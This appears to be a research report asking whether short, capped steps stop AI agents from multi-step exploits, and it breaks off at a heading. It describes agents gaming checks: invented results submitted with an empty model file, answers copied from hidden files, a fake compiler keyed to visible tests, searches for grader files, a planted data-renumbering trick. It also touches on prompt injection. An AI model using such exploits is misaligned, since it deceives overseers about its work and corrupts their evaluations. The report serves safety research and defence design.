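# Do short, bounded steps keep AI agents from multi-step exploits?

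## Steps, exploits and the argument for keeping steps short

An AI agent is a language model that works with tools. It can run a program, edit a file, search the web or send a message, then look at the result and choose its next move, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

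Developers often split an agent's longer jobs into short steps, mainly to get better work. There is also a safety argument that an agent that only works on a small, isolated piece of a job cannot set up an elaborate way of cheating on it. If that is right, short steps would help even where nobody could recognise the cheating.

The loop itself is simple. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tasks for measuring how often agents cheat, used a plain version of it. The model receives general instructions and a task description, produces a tool call, receives the tool's output, produces another call, and continues until it finishes or 15 minutes run out. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, puts the same loop in symbols. The agent chooses its action at time t on the basis of a history

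h_t = (c, a_0, o_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where c holds the instructions and the descriptions of the tools, each a is an earlier action, and each o is what came back from it. The text that the model can see while it works is its context. If the agent is to use anything from its earlier work, that thing must be in the context or in some place, such as a file, from which a tool call can fetch it.

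### Cutting a task into steps

Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers will cancel their contracts. It gives an agent a file of past customers and four jobs: clean the data, train a predictor on some of the customers, evaluate it on the others, and write a report. An automatic check then opens only the report and accepts the work if the stated accuracy is at least 90%. A predictor trained and evaluated honestly would reach 80%.

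The company can hand over all four jobs at once and let the agent run, or it can make each job a separate step. A step is a bounded assignment within the larger task, with a check at the end. It usually takes several actions, each of which is one tool call or one reply by the agent. At the hand-off between two steps, the second receives the output or notes of the first. The company can also put a cap on each step, which limits its length (in actions, tokens or time), the tools and files the agent can access, or the context. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

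Real systems combine these approaches in different ways. Anthropic has described a setup for building whole applications in which one agent works in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, a second agent agrees with the first on what "done" will mean, and afterwards it tests the running application against that agreement. The plan for a program that lets users make retro video games had ten sprints, and the agreement for the third listed 27 criteria. The sprints limited the assignment but not the context, since the agents worked in one continuous session. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits everyday office and research requests into at most six subtasks and also restricts what passes between them. A later subtask inherits the submitted answers and files of the earlier ones, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM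 Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the most extreme of these, giving each agent a single elementary operation and only the information needed for it.

Caps on the length of an agent's work are standard. *Setting Limits*, a software documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains how to cap time, messages, tokens, cost or model calls for a whole task or for one block of work within it. The stated purpose is to stop agents that have got stuck.

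Preventing cheating isn't the main reason for dividing the work in any of these systems. Anthropic did it because models lose coherence as their context fills up, and some start to wrap up early when they seem to be near its limit. Zheng and colleagues found that decomposition alone raised their agent's average score on 104 everyday tasks from 0.771 to 0.804. But when Anthropic moved to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the sprints no longer seemed necessary and the engineer in charge removed them. A safety argument for short steps would have to justify them without relying on these other reasons, which may stop applying.

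Cutting a task into short steps also doesn't make the task shorter. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, uses "long-horizon" to describe how many sequential decisions a task requires, whether or not the record fits into one context. A task can therefore be long even if each agent working on it sees only a small part of it.

### Exploits

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the check or reward while failing the purpose of the task. Researchers mostly call this reward hacking or specification gaming, though usage varies. Thaman reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" more broadly for cases where an agent meets the letter of an objective but misses its intent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists both among several closely related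 terms. This report uses "exploit" for all of these, whether or not the agent had anything like an intention.

Wang and colleagues trace exploits to a gap between two quantities. One is the true objective r\*, what the developers want, which they cannot observe directly. The other is the proxy r̃, the score they can compute. The gap is

Δ = r\* − r̃,

and reward hacking occurs when optimization moves a model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. The phone company's r\* is how well the predictor does on customers it has not yet lost, and its r̃ is a number in a report. A great many reports contain the right number, and most of the ways to produce one have nothing to do with a good predictor.

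Thaman's benchmark has a task much like this one, in which the agent must prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. The submission checker verifies that a report file contains three performance figures and that a model file exists. In one run, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, found that it never loads the model file, and submitted invented but plausible figures with an empty file. The submission passed the checker, but Thaman's separate recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

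### One step or several

*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking, and the argument for short steps depends on this distinction. In single-step reward hacking, a policy (the rule an agent uses to pick its actions) "takes an undesired action but receives a high reward". In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and collects a high total reward, and at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for it.

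The phone company could meet either kind of exploit. Suppose that, while writing the report, the agent sees an accuracy of 80% in the evaluation results but writes 93%. That exploit takes place within one step. Now suppose that, while cleaning the data, the agent gives every customer a new record number, odd for those who cancelled and even for those who stayed. While training the predictor, it includes the record number as an input. The predictor then scores close to 100% on the customers set aside for evaluation, and the agent reports that figure truthfully. This exploit needs both steps, because the new numbers would have no effect if the predictor were trained without them, as it normally would be, and the original record numbers would be useless as an input. The predictor is worthless for current customers, because nobody knows yet which of them will cancel and should therefore get an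 odd number.

The second exploit is also much harder to catch. Comparing the report with the evaluation results exposes the invented 93% but reveals nothing wrong with the renumbered data. Farquhar and colleagues give general reasons to expect this. There are potentially far more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human overseer has seen before. In one of their experiments, an agent writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code, and the exploit is to write correct but trivially easy tests.

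Whether an exploit counts as single-step or multi-step depends on how the task is divided into steps. If the phone company merges cleaning and training into one step, the renumbering trick becomes a single-step exploit, even though the agent does exactly what it did before.

The meaning of "step" therefore matters, and it varies widely between authors. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so a step can be as small as one tool call. The "step limit" in *ReflectPO* likewise limits actions. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, counts interactions with the environment but not note-taking or the use of a Python interpreter. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long models can execute a procedure without error, a single turn (one interaction with the model)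 may contain several steps. UK AISI defines a turn as one call to the model, which may set off several tool calls.

Thaman's steps are much bigger. Each is a task in a chain, and successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Five standard steps might therefore take sixty actions. The paper also uses "step" in a smaller sense. The exploit with the empty model file took place in a task that forms one step of a chain, but the paper describes that task as a five-step pipeline.

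From here on, "step" means a bounded assignment and "action" means a single tool call or reply, whatever the original paper calls them. A multi-step exploit therefore needs at least two assignments, and an exploit made of thirty tool calls inside one assignment is single-step. Neither the number of steps nor the number of actions measures how much an agent has done to the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows a run of 98 agent actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

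### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for short steps can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. An elaborate exploit needs preparation. The agent must first do something that gains little or nothing by itself and pays off only later.
2. Preparation needs time, tools that reach whatever the agent has to alter, and knowledge of what comes later in the task.
3. Step caps take away the time, the tools and the knowledge.
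4. So an agent that works in capped steps will not carry out elaborate exploits.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for multi-step exploits, since no single part of such an exploit works alone. It applies less to exploits that are elaborate in other ways, such as those that depend on a clever reading of the checker's code.

The second and third premises are claims about particular agents and caps. To set up the renumbering trick, the agent that cleans the data has to expect that someone will train a predictor on it, and the record number has to end up among the predictor's inputs. To prevent this, a company could show the cleaning agent only the raw file and the cleaning instructions, and fix the list of inputs somewhere the agent cannot write to. A limit of twenty actions per step would do neither of these things, and renumbering a file takes only one action. "Capped" can thus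 describe very different degrees of confinement, so the third premise may be true of some caps but not others.

### What the agent cannot do and what it has no reason to learn

The conclusion says that the agent "will not" carry out such exploits, and this can mean two things.

The argument for short steps can be a claim about run time, that the agent cannot carry out the plan because the cap has removed something the plan needs. The relevant property is the agent's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions while it runs. Developers can influence this without changing how they train the model. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats it as a design choice and compares agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task at the start.

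It can also be a claim about training. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the rewards that come after it in the same attempt. If the phone company trained its agent this way, with a reward for every accepted report, the renumbering would be credited with that reward, and over many attempts the agent could learn to renumber. If training credited each step only with the reward for that step, a reward for clean data would give the agent no reason to prefer doctored record numbers. The optimization horizon is how long after an action a reward can come and still be credited to it. MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, shortens this horizon.

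Either claim can hold without the other. A company can take a model that learned multi-step exploits under ordinary RL and run it in tightly capped steps. The model still has the tendency, so safety depends entirely on how well the caps hold. A company can also train a model with short-range credit and then let it run for hours without caps. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method guarantees nothing in that case, because it removes only the incentive that comes from RL. Longer-range behaviour can have other sources. They point out that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

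The two claims also call for different experiments. To test the claim about run time, a researcher keeps the model fixed, varies the caps and counts exploits. To test the claim about training, the researcher keeps the tasks and rewards fixed, trains several models that differ in how far back credit reaches, and compares what they have learned. A good result in the second experiment is no evidence that a time limit on a finished agent has any effect.

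Two objections apply to both readings. The first is that an exploit may fit inside one step, as the invented 93% does, and Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA does not solve this problem. The second concerns carried state, which is anything one step leaves behind that a later step can read or be affected by. For example, the doctored record numbers are in the cleaned data file, which the training step needs.

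## What limits on length, tools and context each block

To carry out a multi-step exploit, an agent has to find a flaw in the way its work is checked, prepare something that takes advantage of the flaw, and trigger it by the time the check runs. The exploit fails if any of these steps fails, so a limit on length, tools or context only has to prevent one of them.

The flaw exploited by the renumbering trick is that the phone company judges the predictor on customers whose outcomes are already in the data file. The agent has to know or guess this while cleaning the file. Renumbering the records is the preparation, and including the record number among the predictor's inputs is the trigger. These actions belong to different steps, so the agent in the training step also needs a reason to include the record number. It may remember the plan, find a note about it, or notice that the column predicts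 cancellations remarkably well.

Some exploits take fewer steps. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents prediction tasks with a shortcut already in the data. In one task, each row carried an identifier for the user or device it came from, and the same identifiers appeared in the training data and the public test data. An agent could therefore look up a user's known values instead of predicting them, a method that doesn't work for new users. Two language models acting as judges classed 82.5% of the solutions to this task as exploits. The shortcut resembles the doctored record numbers, but the agent didn't have to plant it, so a cap that prevents agents from doctoring data wouldn't block this exploit.

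### Length

A cap on length stops an exploit if the agent runs out of actions, tokens or time before finishing it. This is most likely to happen during the search for a flaw, which may involve reading many files and trying several things. The preparation and trigger can be very short. In the renumbering trick, each takes a single action.

The cap also has to leave room for the legitimate solution, which often takes more steps than the exploit. When it does, any cap that allows the solution also allows the exploit. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to find a file that already contained the answers and copy them.

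A tight cap might even encourage exploits. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted invented figures with an empty model file, its written reasoning cited "time constraints". All 13 models in the benchmark exploited the hard versions of the tasks more often than the standard ones. The hard versions had tighter time and memory budgets, but they also had more data and more decoys, so the budgets may not explain the difference.

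Some evidence suggests that limiting the number of tries helps a little. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average exploit rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the ordinary versions of the tasks from 80% to 83%. These limits applied to whole tasks, though, and there was no later step in which an agent could continue an unfinished exploit.

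### A simple model of the length cap

A small calculation shows what happens when there is a later step. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements.

Suppose an exploit needs k actions, each of which succeeds with probability p, and a step allows b actions. If the exploit is unfinished when a step ends, the next step picks up the thread with probability r. The exploit then takes k/b steps, rounded up, which is written ⌈k/b⌉. The number of hand-offs is one less than the number of steps, so the chance of success is

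P = p^k × r^(⌈k/b⌉ − 1).

If each action succeeds with probability p = 0.95, the chance that all the actions in a 12-action exploit succeed is 0.95^12, or about 54%. With a cap of 4 actions per step, the exploit spans three steps and needs two hand-offs. If each hand-off succeeds with probability r, the exploit's overall chance is 0.54 × r^2, which is about 0.5% when r = 0.1 and about 44% when r = 0.9. A two-action exploit fits into one step, so its chance is about 90% whatever r is.

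The chance of the 12-action exploit under different caps is as follows:

| Actions allowed per step | Hand-offs | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 6 | 1 | 5% | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5% | 14% | 44% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0005% | 2% | 32% |

The cap b enters the formula only through the exponent of r, so if r were 1, step length would make no difference. A length cap therefore works almost entirely through what is lost at the hand-offs between steps. A company that cuts its steps from 12 actions to 4 but lets each agent read everything the earlier ones wrote may only reduce an exploit's chance of success from 54% to 44%.

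The formula counts only the hand-offs that the length cap forces, but the way the work is divided can also force them. The renumbering trick needs only two actions, but they fall in different steps because the agent cannot choose the predictor's inputs while it is cleaning the data. The trick's chance of success is about 0.90 × r, which is 9% if r = 0.1 and 81% if r = 0.9. Allowing fewer actions within each of those steps doesn't change that chance.

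Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If an exploit has a 0.54% chance of succeeding on each of 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0054)^200, or about 66%. So even the good case in the table, with r = 0.1 and four actions per step, offers limited protection to a company that runs the same job every day.

### Which way the model errs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, apply a more general version of this calculation to legitimate tasks. They calculate an agent's chance of finishing a task by multiplying conditional probabilities, one for each stage. Each is the chance that the run can still succeed after that stage, given that it could before. The same reasoning applies to an exploit, but the simple model assumes that all the actions are independent and equally likely to succeed.

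Using one average value for p overstates the chance that the exploit succeeds. If eleven actions are certain to succeed and one has a 40% chance, the average is 95%. Using that average for all twelve actions gives a 54% chance that they all succeed, but the true chance is 40%. Finding the flaw could well be the one hard action.

The formula p^k underestimates the chance of a complete exploit if successes cluster, because it assumes they are independent. An agent that has understood the flaw may get every later action right, while one that has misunderstood it gets most of them wrong. The formula also allows only one try at each action. With one retry, an action that works 95% of the time works 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing all twelve rises to 97%, not counting any losses at hand-offs.

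However, retries and the assigned work both use up actions. The model assumes the exploit can use every action in a step, which makes the exploit look easier than it is. If the assigned work takes two of every four actions, the exploit needs six steps instead of three, and its chance of success at r = 0.9 falls from 44% to 32%.

The 66% figure also depends on the 200 attempts being independent. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes exploited a task and sometimes did not, even when the tasks had identical structures, which gives some support for treating exploits as chance events. But some tasks are exploited far more often than others. The AI evaluator METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 eventually exploited one task in every run, against 0.7% of runs across a broader collection of tasks. If attempts tend to succeed or fail together,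 the company's chance of seeing any exploit is below 66% for the same average rate, but if it sees one, it will probably see many.

Finally, the model leaves out learning, which can raise both p and r. Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent to judge loan applications in two steps. The agent first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Nationality helped predict the correct answer in the artificial data, so the agent could do better by hiding a hint about it in the rewritten text. Under ordinary RL, the agent first learned an exploit that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that did need coordination. An r measured before training may therefore be much too low afterwards.

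### Context

A cap on context can break two links in an exploit. It can lower r by keeping a later step from seeing what an earlier one was doing, and it can hide the information an agent needs to find a flaw. For example, a cleaning agent that sees only the raw file and its own instructions learns nothing from them about the predictor or the accuracy target.

The evidence that hiding a check reduces exploits is fairly strong. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their agents, the exploit rate fell to nearly zero, though performance on the ordinary tasks also fell. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two commercial coding agents rebuild a data table as a library, a set of components that other programs can use. A set of 222 tests checked the library's behaviour through a demonstration program. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while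 they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In seven of those 12 runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. This did not happen in any of the six runs where the agents couldn't run the tests.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. But work that failed its purpose still got a high score. Hiding the tests also lowered scores. The six runs without access passed 148 to 189 tests, while 11 of the 12 runs with access passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, built a real library and passed 161.

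METR found a much larger difference in a less controlled comparison. o3 used exploits more than 43 times as often in a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as in another set. METR notes that the first set may also have been harder, and that the software around the model differed.

These comparisons cover whole tasks in which the agent either could or could not see how its work would be scored. They support the idea that an agent is less likely to exploit a check it knows little about. They don't measure how much hiding a later step's check hinders an early step, or how far a context cap lowers r.

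One way an agent might get around the context cap is to look up what its context leaves out. A cleaning agent with command-line access, for example, could find the training script in a neighbouring folder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models related to o3, when tested with a command-line tool, often considered searching for files belonging to the grader (the program that scores the work) and sometimes did so. A context cap is therefore weak unless access to files is limited to match.

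An agent familiar with customer-data projects could also infer the rest of the phone company's workflow from the raw file alone. A customer file with a column marked "cancelled" is usually used to build a predictor, and people usually judge a predictor by its accuracy on customers set aside for testing. The agent needs to know little more than that to use the renumbering trick. Agents can sometimes recognise public tests too. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking from the unusual structure of a question.

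In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) designed a grading system on the assumption that the agent may know how it works. Only a random value chosen for each run and the protected test information, such as the expected answers, have to stay secret.

An agent can guess the usual order of the work more easily than the details of a particular check. It can infer that a predictor will face an accuracy test, but it has less reason to suspect that the company's automatic check opens only the report. Hiding the later steps should therefore work better against exploits that depend on such details. Even then, the hand-off between steps can leak information. In the loan experiment, the second step received only the rewritten application, and the applicant's nationality still influenced the decision.

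### Tools

A cap on tools can block the preparation or the trigger even if the agent knows the whole workflow. Suppose the cleaning agent can delete duplicates and fill in missing values but cannot change the record numbers. It then cannot prepare the exploit this way, even if it knows exactly how the predictor will be judged. Giving the training agent a list of inputs it cannot alter would block the trigger.

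The cap works only if it restricts what each tool can do as well as how many tools there are. A Python interpreter is one tool, but an agent can use it to rewrite any column in any file it can access. Even the narrowest useful tools may be enough for an exploit. For example, if duplicate customers have conflicting record numbers, the cleaning agent may have to change some of those numbers to do its job.

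*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. One defence has a model choose the tools for a task before the agent reads any untrusted material. This cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. The success rate doesn't carry over to exploits, because the harmful goal here comes from an outsider rather than from the agent's own pursuit of a score. Limiting tools has the same weakness against exploits, though, since any tool the agent needs for honest work can also be used for an exploit.

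Later tests of the same defence differ on how much it reduces task completion. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed the defence's results from AgentDojo's published runs, using 76 tasks. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the defence. In a new set of runs, *NOMOS* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 11.8%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. *NOMOS* attributes this drop to the defence choosing tools once for the whole task and removing some that the agent turns out to need.

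Short steps might reduce that drawback, because the tools needed for a small job are easier to predict. They wouldn't remove it when the next action depends on what the agent finds.

Tools that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. The cleaning agent may need to read the cancellation column to find missing entries and to edit record numbers to resolve duplicates. With both permissions, it can carry out the renumbering. The checklist for reviewing agent systems in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes the related question of whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. According to the paper, most deployments currently have no satisfactory answer.

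When steps have different tools, an exploit could be prepared in one step and carried out in another. *AgentDojo* describes, but does not test, an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. This could work if the agent keeps its context between tasks. The same could happen at the phone company without an outside attacker. The cleaning agent cannot choose the predictor's inputs, but it could leave a suggestion for the training agent, which can. The effect of tool caps on separate steps therefore also depends on r, unless the caps block the preparation itself.

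### Capping each subtask in practice

Some agent systems already limit length, tools and context for each subtask. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a main agent that hands work to subagents, each with a restricted set of tools, a separate context and its own limit on how many rounds it can run. For example, the subagent that explores a program's code can read files but not change them. In early versions, the subagents had all of the main agent's tools, which led to confusion about their roles and to conflicts when two agents updated the same to-do list. The restrictions were meant to fix these problems. The paper reports that they improved focus and efficiency, but does not claim that they reduced exploits.

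The permissions can be even narrower. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to decide which tools and files each subagent should get. In one example, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. Before training, the main agent gave it the whole image folder and three tools for reading and searching. After training, the main agent gave the subagent only the two images, a file describing them and one tool for reading, and the system still completed the task. A phone company that did the same could keep the training script away from the cleaning agent, but would still have to give that agent the customer records.

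There is less direct evidence about the agent's own exploits. Zhong and colleagues found that agents with more tools exploited the larger coding tasks more often and did better on the ordinary versions. But the simpler setup already let agents run any command, so the additional tools probably gave them few new ways to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training, because models have mostly learned to work in setups with such tools.

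In Thaman's benchmark, a package of changes that included less file access, protected grading files and verification of each step reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful work. The reduction came from access limits and better checks; the steps stayed the same length.

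## Whether longer tasks bring more exploits

Two studies from 2026 find more trouble in longer or larger tasks, and a third describes exploits in runs that last for hours. Whether splitting long tasks into short steps would help depends on the reason for the increase. It would help if agents use the extra length to prepare an exploit, but not if they just come across more openings in longer tasks, because the same work split into pieces would contain just as many.

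### Chains of one to seven tasks

Thaman's benchmark varies task length most directly. Its four families of tasks are building a predictor from raw data, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces. Each family has six tasks in a fixed order, and the last two involve checks on hidden data or measurements that only the grader makes. An agent can receive one task alone or a chain in which each task needs the files the previous one produced. In the log family, for example, the agent finds the time window in which something went wrong, extracts certain records from it, and matches them with data stored elsewhere.

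Each of the 13 models attempted five chains at each length from one to seven, or 65 chains per length. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks. The exploit rate rose moderately up to length four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at length five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The rise was much steeper for models trained mainly with reinforcement learning.

Thaman argues that the jump occurs because shortcuts become more tempting once an agent can no longer tell whether its honest work is good enough. In the first four tasks, the agent can check its own work, for instance by counting rows or comparing a file with the required format. The fifth task is the first with criteria the agent cannot check, such as accuracy on hidden data or a memory limit that the grader measures.

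This explanation is plausible, but the design can't separate it from length, because every chain of five or more tasks contains a task that the agent cannot check and no shorter chain does. The jump appears in all four families, but they all put their tasks in the same order, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing the fifth task run alone with the fifth task at the end of a chain would help. Thaman ran tasks separately but reports those results by family, not by position in the chain.

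Thaman also chained very small tasks, such as validating email addresses or comparing version numbers, and saw a similar trend at lower rates, with an average of 2.3% at length five. An agent can check most of that work for itself, so this result suggests that hidden criteria don't fully explain the trend.

The samples are also small. With five chains per length, one exploited chain changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points, and 8.1% of 65 chains is only about five. The overall rise is therefore more credible than the exact shape of the curve.

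### More tasks, more opportunities

Exploits would become more common in longer chains even if agents never planned anything. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of exploiting each task, whatever it did in the others. The chance that a chain of n tasks contains at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n,

which is about 4% for two tasks and 13% for seven. The agent behaves the same way in every task, and the longer chain just gives it more opportunities. If a company handed the seven tasks to seven agents that shared nothing, the chance of at least one exploit would still be 13%. Hand-offs made exploits less likely in the earlier model of the length cap because those exploits stretched over several steps. Here, each exploit needs only one.

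If each task carries the same 2% risk, the total risk climbs steadily. It would jump at five tasks only if the later tasks were riskier than the earlier ones, as Thaman's explanation implies. The table compares the two cases using made-up rates.

| Tasks in the chain | 2% for every task | 0.5% for tasks 1 to 4, 6% for later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 2.0% |
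| 5 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| 7 | 13.2% | 18.6% |

The right-hand column also shows the jump, but it keeps rising after five tasks, whereas Thaman's rates level off. The leveling off may be chance, since few chains contained exploits. It may also occur because exploits cluster. If the agents that exploit the sixth task have mostly exploited the fifth already, a longer chain adds few new cases.

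There is good evidence that exploits cluster when an agent keeps its memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games to play and a file system containing planted shortcuts, such as a file with the answer. Three models played the word-guessing game Wordle in series of ten, remembering the earlier games in each series. They often needed several games to find the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

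This counts in favour of short steps. An agent that started every game with an empty context would have to rediscover the shortcut each time, and might often fail to. Roth and colleagues didn't run the series with the memory wiped between games, so the size of that benefit is unknown. The benefit would also depend on the agent having no other way to leave itself a reminder.

A single run can also contain unrelated exploits. *BenchShield* (2026), which presents a system for finding weaknesses in the software that evaluates agents, reports exploits in 314 of 456 agent runs. Of those 314 runs, 80 contained more than one independent exploit. Splitting such a run into steps would put the exploits in different steps without removing any.

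Cutting a task into steps could even add opportunities for exploits. The most common kind of exploit in Thaman's chains was to invent an intermediate result instead of doing the work to produce it, which is impossible in a task without intermediate results. Each new hand-off gives a company another chance to catch bad work, but it also adds a check that the agent could exploit, and that check may be weaker than the one at the end.

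### Larger programs

Thaman's longest chains have seven tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, covered a much wider range of sizes by having coding agents write 30 programs from scratch. The smallest needs about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, which check each feature separately. A set of hidden tests then checks whether the same features work together. For a database, the visible tests try each command alone, and the hidden ones combine several commands in a single query. The measure of interest is the gap

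Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests passed. A reference version of each program passes both sets, so a gap of zero is always possible.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on programs of every size, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The average gap also grew. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000.

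Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but the gap also includes honest failures to make the parts of a program work together. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Agents much more often wrote features that worked separately but couldn't share information. Because of this, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, even though the agent hadn't cheated.

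Two other results fit this reading. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the main difficulty were designing a large program well. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests, also had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, and the tests used in its development had contained only valid programs.

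SpecBench did produce some clear exploits, and the most striking one succeeded without a long plan. On the compiler task, an agent submitted a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, an agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run favoured whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the fake over the real compiler without any agent needing to plan for this.

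The agents in this experiment already worked in time-limited steps. At each step, an agent had ten minutes to improve the code, or twenty for compilers, and the visible tests ran at the end. An agent produced the fake compiler in one of these steps. Ten minutes is a generous limit for a fast agent, and each agent inherited the code that earlier ones had written. Still, the case shows that a time limit and a check after every step are not enough to prevent exploits when agents can game the check.

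Taking more steps didn't close the gap either, and in several settings the gap widened late in the run. An earlier version of the study found a bigger effect on 43 tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors. Agents could measure how fast their code ran in isolation, but the goal was to speed up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks where the code ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

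That comparison holds the tasks and checks fixed, so it is unusually informative about longer runs. But it varies the number of steps, not their size. Its result is also what one would expect from repeatedly picking the best score on an imperfect test. With more tries, more tasks appear to improve, and not all of those improvements are real. A company that replaces ten long steps with a hundred short ones, and always keeps the version with the best score, could run into the same problem.

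### Runs that last for hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 software tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents had two to ten hours. The tasks included rebuilding existing programs in another language and cloning well-known web applications. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs.

A language model then helped to audit the record of each run. The audit found at least one attempted exploit in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work containing a clear exploit. None of these 132 submissions earned a reward. The tasks had strong defences because Desai and colleagues had used agents to look for exploits before releasing them, and had fixed 12 that the agents found. The true rates may be higher, since the audit would miss any exploit that left no trace in the record.

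These figures can't show that long tasks bring more exploits, because the study has no short tasks for comparison. Exploit rates did vary widely between models on the same 20 tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 in none.

The study is more useful for its data on how much work exploits take. Several attempts took 30 to 40 actions or more, so elaborate exploits do occur in practice. But the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. If honest work takes ten million tokens, an exploit in that range takes between 500,000 and 4.5 million. A limit of five million would stop the honest work but allow the exploit. This supports the earlier point that a limit high enough for honest work is often high enough for the exploit too.

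A limit on each step could work better than a limit on the whole task. If each step is limited to 20 actions, a 35-action exploit would involve at least one hand-off, and the next agent would have to continue the exploit. Desai and colleagues didn't test whether it would.

The records also indicate when agents turned to exploits. In one run, the agent worked for about 25 actions, concluded that it could not finish the task honestly, and then devised a way around the checks. Another agent turned to an exploit after about 510 actions. A third did a lot of real work before settling on one around action 1,500. None of these exploits looks planned from the start. The agents planned them only after doing the task honestly had become difficult, and over a much shorter stretch than the whole task. To prevent such exploits, short steps would have to interrupt that stretch, and limiting the agent's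 view of the rest of the project might not help much.

### Length and difficulty

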